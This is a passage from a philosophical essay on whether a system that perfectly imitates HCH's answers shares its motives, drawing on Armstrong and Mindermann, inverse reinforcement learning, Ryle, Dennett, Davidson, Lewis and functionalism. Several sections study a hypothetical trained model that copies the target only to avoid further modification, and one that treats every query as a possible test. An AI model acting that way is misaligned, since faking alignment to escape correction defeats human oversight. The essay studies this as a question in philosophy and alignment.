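| First woman | 0.9 × 1 × (−8) = −7.2 | 0.1 × 1 × 92 = 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Second woman | 0.75 × 1.2 × (−8) = −7.2 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 92 = 9.2 | 2.0 |

Both buy the policy, and both would refuse it at any price above $10,000. The columns agree for every other bet as well.

One might hope that new evidence would drive the women apart, since they start from different beliefs. It doesn't. Let e be any piece of evidence and let L(e | s) be its probability if s is the true state, on which the two agents agree. By Bayes' rule, p(s | e) = p(s) · L(e | s)/p(e), and similarly for q. The second agent's expected utility after learning e is then

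Two agents with different beliefs and desires can make the same choices, even after learning new evidence. Suppose one agent has prior p and utilities uₛ, which may depend on the state s, while the other has prior q and utilities vₛ = [p(s)/q(s)] · uₛ, with p and q positive in every state. If both assign the same likelihood L(e | s) to evidence e and update by Bayes' rule, the second agent's expected utility for an act f is Σ q(s | e) · vₛ(f(s)) = Σ [q(s) · L(e | s)/q(e)] · [p(s)/q(s)] · uₛ(f(s)) = [p(e)/q(e)] · Σ p(s | e) · uₛ(f(s)). The factor p(e)/q(e) is positive and the same for every act, so both agents rank the acts identically, and their choices among those acts can't reveal which agent has which beliefs and desires.

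The factor p(e)/q(e) is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking of acts doesn't change. Because e was arbitrary, the result holds after any amount of evidence. Agents who disagree about L can match too, if each state's description includes the evidence and the rescaling is done over these finer states.

Suppose a medical test comes out badly, and a bad result has a probability of 0.2 if the husband will recover and 0.8 if he won't. The first woman's estimate of recovery falls from 90 to 69 per cent, and the second's from 75 to 43. The first now expects him to recover and the second doesn't, yet each would pay at most about $30,800 for the insurance.

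These women want different things, since one cares much more than the other about having money if her husband recovers. However, they match only in their choices between acts with payoffs. If asked how likely recovery was, they would give different honest answers. To match on every query, at least one of them would have to choose her words for their consequences, as she chooses insurance, which would make her partly an actor again. So the rescaling shows that choices alone cannot reveal motives, but it doesn't produce two sincere speakers who always say the same thing.

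Tsakas proposes a way to tell such women apart by their bets alone. Suppose that the husband enters a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug. Once it is settled whether he recovers, his wife doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets on the treatment, conditional on each outcome, reveal her beliefs about it. If the first woman thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery from 90 to 95 per cent, a second woman who puts his chance without the drug at 75 per cent could match all her bets only by believing that his chance of getting the drug was about 48 per cent. If both women accept the official figure of 50, their bets must differ. The method works because it adds assumptions about what the wife believes and doesn't care about, and Tsakas describes it as exchanging one outside assumption for another that is easier to defend.

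### Planners and rewards

The women choose well by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption too, because people are often irrational in systematic ways. They split an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that fixes the action in every state, so the planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the whole policy from the start, like somebody who knows a target's answer to every query, and can learn nothing more by watching.

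Any reward function at all then fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it receives. Among the pairs that fit are:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

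More generally, if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then proceeds as p would. The two reversals cancel, so a perfect maximiser of R behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. In the tic-tac-toe position described earlier, the search player scores squares 3, 6 and 9 as +1, 0 and −1 and takes the highest. A player who scores them as −1, 0 and +1 and takes the lowest also moves to 3. On this description, the player wants to lose and makes the worst possible move for that goal on every turn.

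Armstrong and Mindermann also draw a consequence from an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. An agent's regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of the best achievable. An assistant that doesn't know which reward function R is right can't choose a safe compromise, because for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

The pair of opposites is the most striking of these results but the least convincing example of different motives. If a program always takes the move with the lowest number, it is natural to read the numbers as measuring how bad each move is. On that reading the program wants to win, like the original, so we seem to have two descriptions of one player. The mathematics shows that many descriptions fit a complete record of behaviour, but we need a further premise to conclude that different systems could really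 be as those descriptions say. That premise is plausible for some pairs. The first pair in the list fairly describes the table player, which makes its moves without valuing anything. The second suits a player who wants only to make the prescribed moves, much like the woman with the sponsor.

### Rewards that a full policy leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even for an agent whose planner is known and works perfectly. Suppose one walker enjoys climbing and doesn't care about views, and another cares only about the view from the top. If every climb leads to a view, they will choose the same walks.

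*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives an exact account of this for agents who receive a small bonus for keeping their choices varied. Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including everything the agent expects later, let γ be the discount on future rewards and let λ be the strength of the bonus. The standard equations for such an agent can be solved for the reward:

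R(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows. Knowing the policy π fixes only the first term. V could be any function of the states, and each choice of V gives a different reward function that leads to exactly the same policy. The walkers differ in just this way. For the one who loves climbing, arriving at the top is worth nothing further, whereas for the other all the value is still to come.

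The same paper shows that an observer who knows the agent's policy under two different discount rates, or under sufficiently different rules about where each action leads, can determine the reward up to a constant. A cable car would distinguish the walkers, because only one of them would take it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons between courses of action. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, someone who needs the reward only to compute the best policy can use any reward that has the same best policies as the true one.

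A perfect match covers much more than one policy in one setting, since the queries can include questions about cable cars, which two honest walkers would answer differently. The results on known planners therefore caution against inferring motives from a limited range of situations, but they tell us less about a match on every query. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is different, because observing the agent in more situations doesn't remove it.

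### Motives in a trained imitator

The same ambiguities arise in training, because a penalty computed from a model's answers is the same for any two models that give the same answers. One model might try to answer each question well, by the standards of the people in HCH. Another might aim only at a low penalty. A third might want something unrelated and expect that answering like HCH will prevent further changes to it. If all three give HCH's answers throughout training, they receive identical penalties. Which one a developer ends up with depends on other things, such as the network's initial state and which changes to it were easiest to make.

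These models would probably diverge later. A convincing message that training was over would remove the second and third models' reasons for copying HCH. Neither would then be a perfect match unless its reason survived every such message, which could happen if it never believed them. A model that regarded every query as a possible test would keep giving HCH's answers, and it would be a perfect actor without anything like Putnam's ideology. Whether training could produce such thorough suspicion is an empirical question, and it is hard to see why the suspicion should hold without exception, but the philosophical argument requires only that it could.

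### The motive that never shows

Someone who thinks that behaviour determines motives can reply that we attribute motives to explain what people do. If an actor would never depart from its part on any query, including queries that nobody ever puts to it, a secret motive explains nothing it does, so there is no reason to say it has one.

This misdescribes the suspicious model. Its hidden aim explains every answer it gives, because if somebody removed only that aim, the model would no longer have a reason to copy HCH. The reply is incomplete because it covers only changes to the query, not changes inside the system. A defender of the reply may refuse to count internal changes, but whether they count is the point in dispute.

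The reply is stronger against a motive that plays no part in producing the performance. The paid tic-tac-toe player's dislike of the game doesn't affect her moves, but it does affect how bored she feels and what she thinks about while she waits for her turn, just as the super-super-spartan's pain affects his silent thoughts. If a supposed motive had no effect on anything, including thoughts and feelings, the reply would succeed, and we should stop attributing that motive.

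An actor who can never be diverted from its part does simply want to give HCH's answers, but its motives still differ from those of the people in the tree. They want to get the question right and would be pleased to learn that they had made a mistake and could correct it, whereas the actor wants its answer to match theirs, mistake included.

### Whether simplicity can choose

If several sets of motives fit the same behaviour, perhaps we should accept the simplest. Putnam thought that simplicity and coherence could help us choose between explanations, but he applied them to evidence from inside the head. When behaviourists objected that his story about super-super-spartans, who feel pain but never show or admit it, was untestable, he answered that scientists might detect waves from human brains that a simple scheme could decode into coherent English, revealing people's unspoken thoughts. If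 the same scheme worked on super-super-spartans, the best explanation would be that it revealed their thoughts too. We accept that there is cadmium in the sun on similar grounds, because the spectral lines fit a large body of theory, though nobody has tested that theory on the sun itself. Putnam allowed that further evidence could overturn the conclusion, for example if scientists discovered a second kind of wave that decoded into gloating about how the first kind had fooled the Earthlings.

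Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether we could choose between explanations by their simplicity when behaviour is the only evidence. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits a policy contains enough information to compute that policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The odd pairs listed above consist of the policy plus a few short instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Reversing the signs in a pair also takes only a short instruction, so a sensible account of what a person wants is hardly simpler than one in which she wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it.

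They also argue that the sensible account is much more complex than the minimum, because it has to specify each human bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples. The results also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the single character "0". They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations be short to write, but leave it to intuition how short is short enough.

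People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. We have reason to rely on such assumptions when we judge other people, because they are built and brought up much as we are, but it is less clear that we can rely on them when we judge a neural network.

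Simplicity might still be a guide if training tended to produce simple mechanisms, which is an empirical claim about the inside of networks. The relevant simplicity would then be that of the mechanism, and it is uncertain which imitator training would favour. The actor needs everything required to work out HCH's answers, plus a separate aim and some reasoning that connects the two. But the aim could be very short, and the reasoning could be something any capable model does anyway, while the sincere imitator needs to have the standards of the people in the tree as its own. An interpretivist doesn't need evidence about mechanisms, because on that view simplicity is part of what makes one interpretation the best.

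## The view that matched behaviour settles what a system wants

The argument from perfect actors assumes that a motive is something inside a person that produces what she does, so that a different motive could produce the same behaviour. Several philosophers reject this assumption and think that when we say what somebody wants, we are describing how she acts and would act, not a hidden part of her. If they are right, perfectly matched behaviour may be enough for shared motives. However, they disagree about which facts determine what somebody wants, and on some of their views an imitator could give all of HCH's answers without wanting what HCH wants.

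### Motives as dispositions

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that giving the motive for an act is different from giving its cause. If a glass breaks, we can explain this by naming the event that caused it, such as a stone hitting the glass. We can also say that the glass was brittle, which describes a tendency rather than an event: it would fly into pieces if something struck or twisted it sharply. Ryle thought that a motive explains an act in this second way. On his view, a man who boasts to a stranger out of vanity does so because he tends to do whatever he thinks will win admiration or envy, and meeting the stranger gave him the chance, not because he first felt a twinge of vanity.

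Ryle supports this by arguing that motives are not inner feelings that cause behaviour. A student who is keen on symbolic logic may work at it all afternoon, but if his interest consisted of inner urges, he would have no motive for studying between them. A stronger interest would also distract him more from the logic, because an acute feeling is hard to ignore. This is a good argument that motives are not feelings, but a motive could still be an inner state that nobody feels, as a state of a computer program might be.

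Ryle's argument from how we discover motives applies to unfelt states too. If motives were hidden events, nobody could check a claim about somebody else's motive, yet people do this fairly well. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid post for a humble government job, and his friends wonder whether he did so out of patriotism or to escape military service. They consider whether his words and actions on other occasions fit a timid man who hates regimentation, or a man who cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war. Ryle thinks the man learns his own lasting motives in much the same way, though he has more memories to go on and is less impartial. Putnam could answer that this shows only what our evidence for motives is, just as symptoms are only evidence of polio.

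Ryle's description of vanity includes much that nobody else can see, so he did not treat motives as only patterns of outward behaviour. The vain man has rosy daydreams about his own successes, avoids remembering his failures and feels a sinking sensation when an eminent person forgets his name. Dennett remarks in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that Ryle knew better than to define vanity in terms of inputs and outputs. So if Hugh is vain, an imitator of HCH will boast wherever he would, but it will share his vanity fully only if it also has something like his daydreams. Asking it whether it daydreams can't settle this, because it will say whatever Hugh would say.

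### The intentional stance

Dennett began to develop a different account in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which concerns systems whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this method with two others. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as its makers intended. We do this when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, and we don't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

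Taking the *intentional stance* means treating a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it could have noticed, and what it ought to want, starting with basics such as food, comfort and survival. Then we predict that it will do what would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations where we have to.

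Dennett claims that all there is to having beliefs is being reliably predictable when treated as having beliefs and desires. A system believes something if that belief appears in the best interpretation of it, meaning the most predictive one. He treats desires the same way.

Dennett denies that a lectern has desires, even though we can predict that it will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there. His reason is that we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up a desire to fit. In chess, by contrast, assuming that an opponent wants to win narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones, and most of us could not narrow them that far any other way.

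Robert Nozick objected that, on this view, whether a system has desires seems to depend on how clever the observer is. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone, and who would no more need to mention our beliefs than an engineer needs to mention a thermostat's. Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. The Martians would therefore be missing something real. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way, they would not understand what had happened.

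This definition doesn't mention inner facts, but Dennett thinks that complicated behaviour severely limits what a system can be like inside. His example starts from a thermostat. Strictly, we should say only that it wants more of something, rather than that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, because with a different sensor and switch it could regulate the water in a tank. If we then give it sight, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, each addition makes its insides more complicated and leaves fewer other jobs it could do unaltered. Eventually only one reading of its inner states is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. For Dennett, an inner state represents the room because of the part it plays in controlling the system's behaviour.

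### Patterns in behaviour

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains more exactly what the Martians would miss. Dennett borrows Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description shorter than itself. A series has a pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of black and white bars ten dots wide, with nine dots out of place, a shorter description can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions at about ten bits each. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind, which summarise a great deal of behaviour briefly but with some mistakes.

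The tic-tac-toe table passes this test. Listing its choice in each of the 4,520 positions takes about 7,800 bits, since there are at most nine squares to choose from and fewer as the board fills. A program that searches every line of play for a win and takes the lowest-numbered of the best squares fits into fewer than 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. So "it plays to win" describes a real pattern in the table's moves, even though the table doesn't calculate how to win.

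Dennett accepts that different processes can produce the same pattern. He made some of his striped pictures by printing sharp bars and scattering errors over them, and others by scattering dots more thickly around five centres and then repeatedly applying a filter that sharpened the edges. A close look can distinguish the two kinds of picture, because the filter tends to misplace edges slightly. Even so, Dennett says, it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe them all as bars.

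Dennett used the pictures to argue with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentences in a language of the brain and that our behaviour shows them through a layer of noise, like the printed bars. Dennett thought that many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, could together produce the order we see. In 1981 he expected some version of the language hypothesis to turn out correct, but denied that it had to be.

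### Understanding a stranger from scratch

Donald Davidson, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without knowing any of his language. She can't learn in detail what he believes and intends without understanding him, so she has to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his sentences together. If he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, in which case he is right, or that the sun is shining, in which case he is always wrong about the weather. Under the principle of charity, she should prefer interpretations on which he is mostly right.

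Davidson needed evidence that doesn't presuppose an interpretation. As a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity* shows, he chose the speaker's attitude of accepting a sentence as true, which an interpreter can notice before she knows what the sentence means. But accepting a sentence is still a state of mind, and a person can say a sentence without accepting it.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gave the interpreter much more to go on. He imagined that we know every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system, including everything inside him, and have to deduce his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. David Lewis proposed several principles to guide the deduction, among them these:

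- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, given the same basic values and the same way of learning from evidence.
- *Rationalisation*: Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of what he does. If his arm goes up, we must attribute attitudes that make raising it a good idea.

Lewis's principle of charity takes account of Karl's place in the world, so the interpreter also needs to know Karl's life history, especially the evidence he has come across. Dennett's interpreter uses this history too, but only to make good predictions. For Lewis, attitudes that made no sense given Karl's history would be the wrong ones, even if they led to good predictions.

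In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later wrote that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". His question would have been the right one if Karl were unique, but other members of Karl's kind also matter. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and best developed "internalist" one that he knows, meaning roughly that it explains what thoughts are about by facts about the thinker and not by the thinker's surroundings. So Lewis relies heavily on behaviour but doesn't treat it as the only thing that counts.

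### Which views make the match sufficient

These philosophers did not discuss HCH, so the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts. The last two columns indicate whether the system would share the motives of the people in the tree.

| | Table player and search player | Perfect imitator of HCH | Perfect actor copying HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Probably no motive in either | Shares the outward part | Different private plans, so a different motive |
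| Dennett | Both want to win, in a thin sense | Shares them, as far as answers can show them | Shares them too |
| Davidson | Neither accepts any sentences, so there is nothing to interpret | Shares them if it accepts what it says | Doesn't accept what it says, so it differs |
| Lewis | May differ, because the physical facts do | May differ, because its insides and history do | Differs |

Ryle has a reason to say that the table player has no motive, because he distinguishes between acting from a motive and acting from habit. Someone who acts from habit does the same thing whether or not he is paying attention and doesn't try to improve, while someone with a motive acts more or less carefully and critically. But Ryle also says that acting carefully doesn't involve an extra inner operation, such as planning before each move, so he can't credit the search player with a motive merely because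 it compares moves. Neither player notices mistakes or tries a better method, so Ryle would probably deny that either has a motive.

Dennett can say that both players want to win, much as a thermostat wants a room to be warmer, but it is less clear which game they want to win. Tic-tac-toe has the same structure as a game in which two people take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. One can write the numbers in a square so that the winning sets of three are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. If the squares were relabelled with these numbers, either player could play the number game using the same method, so nothing in the player makes its desire about tic-tac-toe in particular.

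For a perfect imitator of HCH, Dennett's criterion gives a clear result, which one can write as a formula although he doesn't. An interpretation i attributes certain beliefs and desires to a system. Somebody who accepts it will expect answer a to query q with probability i(a | q). Its score for a system S could be

score(i, S) = E[ log i(a | q) ] − length(i)

with q drawn from some distribution over queries and a drawn from S's own answers. The first term rewards good predictions and the second penalises long interpretations. If M is a perfect match for T, their answers have the same probabilities, so score(i, M) = score(i, T) for every interpretation i. Whatever interpretation is best for one system is then best for the other. The weight given to length doesn't matter, and nobody has to look inside either system.

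This result covers only what answers can show. Hugh also eats, sleeps and goes home in the evening, and an interpretation of him should predict those things too. Dennett also holds that what a belief is about depends on the believer's links to the world. When Hugh says he hopes the boiler in his cellar is on, he means his own boiler. The imitator produces the same sentence but has no cellar. It could share Hugh's desire to give accurate answers much more easily than his desire for a warm house.

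Dennett calls a person's "unextorted word" the best evidence of what she wants. One could argue that the imitator's statements about its own wishes are extorted, because during training the trainer adjusts it whenever it departs from what HCH would say. But parents also correct what their children say, and we don't stop believing people for that reason. It may be better to ask whether the wishes the imitator reports predict the rest of what it does. If all it does is answer queries, they predict its behaviour as well as they would predict HCH's.

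The views differ most sharply over the perfect actor. An interpreter could say that it wants to answer well by the standards of the people in HCH's tree, or that it wants something else and copies HCH to get it. Both interpretations predict the same answers, but the second is longer because it adds a further aim to HCH's standards. By Dennett's criterion the first is therefore better, and we should say that the actor sincerely wants to answer well.

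Davidson's choice of evidence lets him avoid that conclusion, because the actor says things it doesn't accept as true. But this only helps if something other than its answers determines what it accepts. If answers alone decide, the actor accepts everything it says, and Davidson must agree with Dennett. Ryle mentions a hypocrite who wrinkles his brow to seem perplexed, and Ryle can distinguish him from a perplexed man by what the hypocrite privately plans and imagines. Lewis can also appeal to history. When a sponsor pays a woman to play tic-tac-toe, the offer is one of the facts about her life, and anyone in her place would see the point of accepting it.

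### When several interpretations fit equally well

The argument so far assumes that a system's behaviour has one best interpretation. Dennett thinks there may be more than one, which changes what it means for two systems to share motives.

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, interpreting a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but differ in detail, and sometimes they make different predictions. When a prediction fails, each of them puts it down to noise. Suppose that over 1,000 predictions they agree on 900, of which 850 are right. Of the 100 on which they disagree, Brown is right on 50 and Jones on the other 50, with no pattern that would help either to improve, so each has 900 successes. Dennett says there may then be no deeper fact about whose account gives Ella's real beliefs.

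The disagreement may be serious, as when Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett doesn't think this necessarily makes Brown's account better, because Jones will have been right on other occasions. We can still reject some interpretations. One example is the claim that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, if its defender then has to invent a further story to explain the mistake.

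Davidson regarded this indeterminacy as harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed because Brown and Jones can bet against each other, unlike people who use different temperature scales. Dennett seems to be right about cases like Ella's. The two women who buy the same insurance are an intermediate case. A formula converts one woman's attitudes into the other's, as with temperature scales, but their honest answers would still differ.

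If two systems' behaviour matches perfectly, any interpretation that fits one fits the other equally well. When several interpretations tie, saying that the systems have the same motives can only mean that the same interpretations are admissible for both. It would be a mistake to apply Brown's account to HCH and Jones's to the imitator and conclude that the two want different things, because each account fits both. Likewise, the tic-tac-toe player can be described as wanting to win or as wanting to lose and always failing, and both descriptions fit any system that matches it perfectly.

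This guarantee gives less reason to trust an imitator than it seems to. If HCH's answers fit a benevolent interpretation and a less benevolent one equally well, so do the imitator's, and the match doesn't help us decide between them. In 1981 Dennett thought such ties hardly matter in practice for creatures as complicated as people. He cited John McCarthy's comparison with codes, in which a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. But the planner-and-reward results show that even a complete record of behaviour can't exclude every rival interpretation unless we assume something about how rational the agent is. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality, which gives him a reason to reject the idea that a player is trying to lose and always failing.

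### Goals attributed to AI systems

Some alignment researchers have used Dennett's account to decide when an AI system counts as having a goal. A simpler suggestion is that a system has a goal if it maximises some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Rohin Shah pointed out that everything then has a goal, because some function always gives 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else, like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's rewards. An interpretivist can dismiss this function, like the desires of the lectern, because it is as long as a list of what the system did and so doesn't help anyone predict the system.

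Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this idea into a calculation in 2018. Their program takes the path of something moving around a small artificial world and compares two kinds of explanation for it. The mover could be a device, which responds to what has happened so far according to a fixed rule, or an agent, which learns and pursues a reward. The program gives simpler explanations a higher starting probability and then updates on the observed path. It classified something running in circles as a device and something heading straight for a particular place as an agent, while other paths fell in between. Because the program uses only the observed path, two movers that always took the same path would get the same classification.

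Shah has suggested that a system which behaves in a goal-directed way only because it is looking at some other agent is not goal-directed itself. This would exclude many imitators, including any that worked out what HCH would say and repeated it. An interpretivist would reply that people also learn many of their goals by copying others. That reply is reasonable when the copier goes on to pursue the goal in new situations, but it doesn't settle the case of a system that has to consult its model of somebody else every time. Shah also thought that defining goals by how well they explain behaviour captures what people mean by the word, but tells us little about the risks from AI.

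In debates about those risks, some writers call a similar view *goal reductionism*. It holds that a network's goals are just regularities in what it does, and that no separate goal inside the network directs the rest of it. One defender has argued that behaviourism is more plausible for AI than for people, because the equations used to train language models directly raise the probability of some outputs and lower that of others. But training does this by changing the network's internal weights, and many different weight settings would produce the same outputs. A critic pointed out that goals can also be reduced to something other than behaviour, such as an internal mechanism.

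Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it maximises that function. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that keeps moving towards cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its behaviour is as good as any available to it, and a careless definition would count it as wanting the cheese. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues may already exclude the stone, and that measuring a system's capabilities before asking about its goals could fix such problems.

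Their more serious objection is that we can always describe a goal in more or less detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may only want to stop other mice from eating the cheese. New experiments could rule out some of these, but we could always divide each remaining goal into more specific ones. This problem is less severe for a system that answers questions, since we can ask it whether cream cheese would do, but its answers also need interpretation.

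Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two groups of points, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it can't be recognised from the weights, though they acknowledge that the classifiers' own biases may explain the failure. The experiment gives little reason to think that large models' goals are undetectable, because sorting points is very different from wanting something, and researchers who study large models usually examine a network's activity while it works, which may reveal more than its weights.

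They infer that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. Several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. This goes further than Dennett, who insists that the success of an interpretation is objective. Their view still supports the claim that matching systems have matching motives, provided that one applies the same framework to both and considers only their answers, because any such measure must then give both the same result. If the framework also covers the network's internal workings, the results may differ.

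### Objections and replies

Ryle accepts that if motives are only patterns in what people do, they don't cause actions. He thinks events such as a neighbour asking for the salt cause our actions, and that politeness is just our readiness to respond. Dennett says that when a pattern lets us predict what people will do, we have found a cause, because we can change one thing and see the effect on another. For example, a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people who see it in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the style of the letters would make much less difference than changing their meaning.

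Another objection is that interpretivists don't really believe in desires. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of an emerging consensus that beliefs and desires do not exist, "strictly speaking", although we can't do without the words. If that were so, any two systems would have the same desires only because neither had any. Dennett's considered view is milder. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are not pieces of matter, but which physicists can locate and use and whose positions no one gets to choose. A uniform ring and a uniform disc both have their centre of gravity in the middle, although the ring has no matter there. On this view, two systems with quite different insides could share a desire in the same way.

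The suspicious model, which copies HCH because it thinks that every query may be a test, is a harder case for Dennett. By his criterion it sincerely wants to answer well, but engineers who examined its computations might find the plan that produces each answer. Dennett considers a similar problem about Ella, since someone who looked closely enough at her in the last moments before she pulls the trigger would find evidence favouring Brown's account over Jones's. He replies that anyone who looks that closely has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and that both interpreters had already agreed to treat such details as noise.

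This reply is plausible for Ella, whose last moments are a brief exception in a long life, but the model's plan is involved in everything it says. The plan would also help the engineers predict the effects of changes inside the model. They would state these predictions in terms of what the model wants and believes, so they would still be taking the intentional stance.

An interpretivist can require a good interpretation to get predictions of this kind right. The actor and the sincere imitator then have different motives, but two systems could match on every query and still have different best interpretations. If the interpretivist doesn't require this, matching on every query is still enough for shared motives, but the actor counts as sincere. Dennett would find that choice hard to justify, because he judges interpretations by how much they predict.

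## The view that motives depend on the causes inside the system

Dennett could distinguish the suspicious model from a sincere one only by asking how each would respond to changes inside it. Causal-role functionalists start from that question. They identify a motive by its causes and effects, including its effects on other inner states, so two systems could give the same answer to every query and still not share a motive.

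### Two kinds of functionalism

All functionalists define a mental state by the job it does, whatever it is made of. *What is functionalism?* (Block 1996) compares mental states to carburettors. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an engine is a carburettor, whether it is brass or plastic. Functionalists disagree about how much of a system's inner working counts as part of the job.

Input-output functionalists hold that a system has a motive if something inside it makes it respond to its surroundings as a being with that motive would, however it does so. The philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, reject this view but explain its appeal with the example of an amplifier, which is anything that turns its inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs, no matter how.

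This view differs from behaviourism because it requires the causes of behaviour to be internal. If distant puppeteers produced all of Jane's normal-seeming behaviour, a behaviourist might credit her with a mind like ours, but an input-output functionalist wouldn't. For the same reason, an imitator that secretly forwarded each query to HCH and passed on the reply would have no motives of its own.

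When two systems each produce their own answers, input-output functionalists and behaviourists reach the same verdict about whether they share motives. Input-output functionalists describe the inner states of the target and the imitator only by the answers they would produce. If those answers are the same for every query, so are the descriptions, and the imitator must have whatever motives the target has. A behaviourist would reach that verdict without mentioning inner states. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, call the thesis that subjects with the same dispositions to behave are psychologically identical "supervenient behaviourism". They think Blockhead refutes it, along with input-output functionalism and the theories of Dennett and Davidson.

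Causal-role functionalists avoid the collapse by adding a requirement about inner states. As Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), a behaviourist thinks that a system wants something if enough statements of the form "it will emit O given I" are true of it. A causal-role functionalist also asks which inner states the input leads to and how those states affect one another. By the functionalist's standard, behaviourism is too *liberal*, Block's term for a theory that attributes minds to things that lack them.

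### Two drinks machines

Block's example of an inner state is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels, worth five cents, and dimes, worth ten. It has two states:

| | Nothing in credit | Five cents in credit |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to "five cents in credit" | Coke; go to "nothing in credit" |
| Dime | Coke; stay in "nothing in credit" | Coke and a nickel; go to "nothing in credit" |

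This is a *machine table*, which gives an output and a next state for every combination of state and input. Putnam proposed in the 1960s that mental states are the states in some far more complicated table of this kind. Block suggests thinking of the left-hand state as wanting a dime and the right-hand one as wanting a nickel, though he adds that no functionalist would claim that a drinks machine wants anything. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so either gears or transistors could implement them.

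Now imagine a counting machine, which also keeps track of whether it has sold an even or an odd number of Cokes:

| | Even, nothing | Even, five cents | Odd, nothing | Odd, five cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | No output; go to "even, five cents" | Coke; go to "odd, nothing" | No output; go to "odd, five cents" | Coke; go to "even, nothing" |
| Dime | Coke; go to "odd, nothing" | Coke and a nickel; go to "odd, nothing" | Coke; go to "even, nothing" | Coke and a nickel; go to "even, nothing" |

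If a customer inserts a nickel, a dime and another dime, both machines give nothing for the first coin, a Coke and a nickel for the second, and a Coke for the third. The machines respond identically to every sequence of coins, although one has two inner states and the other has four.

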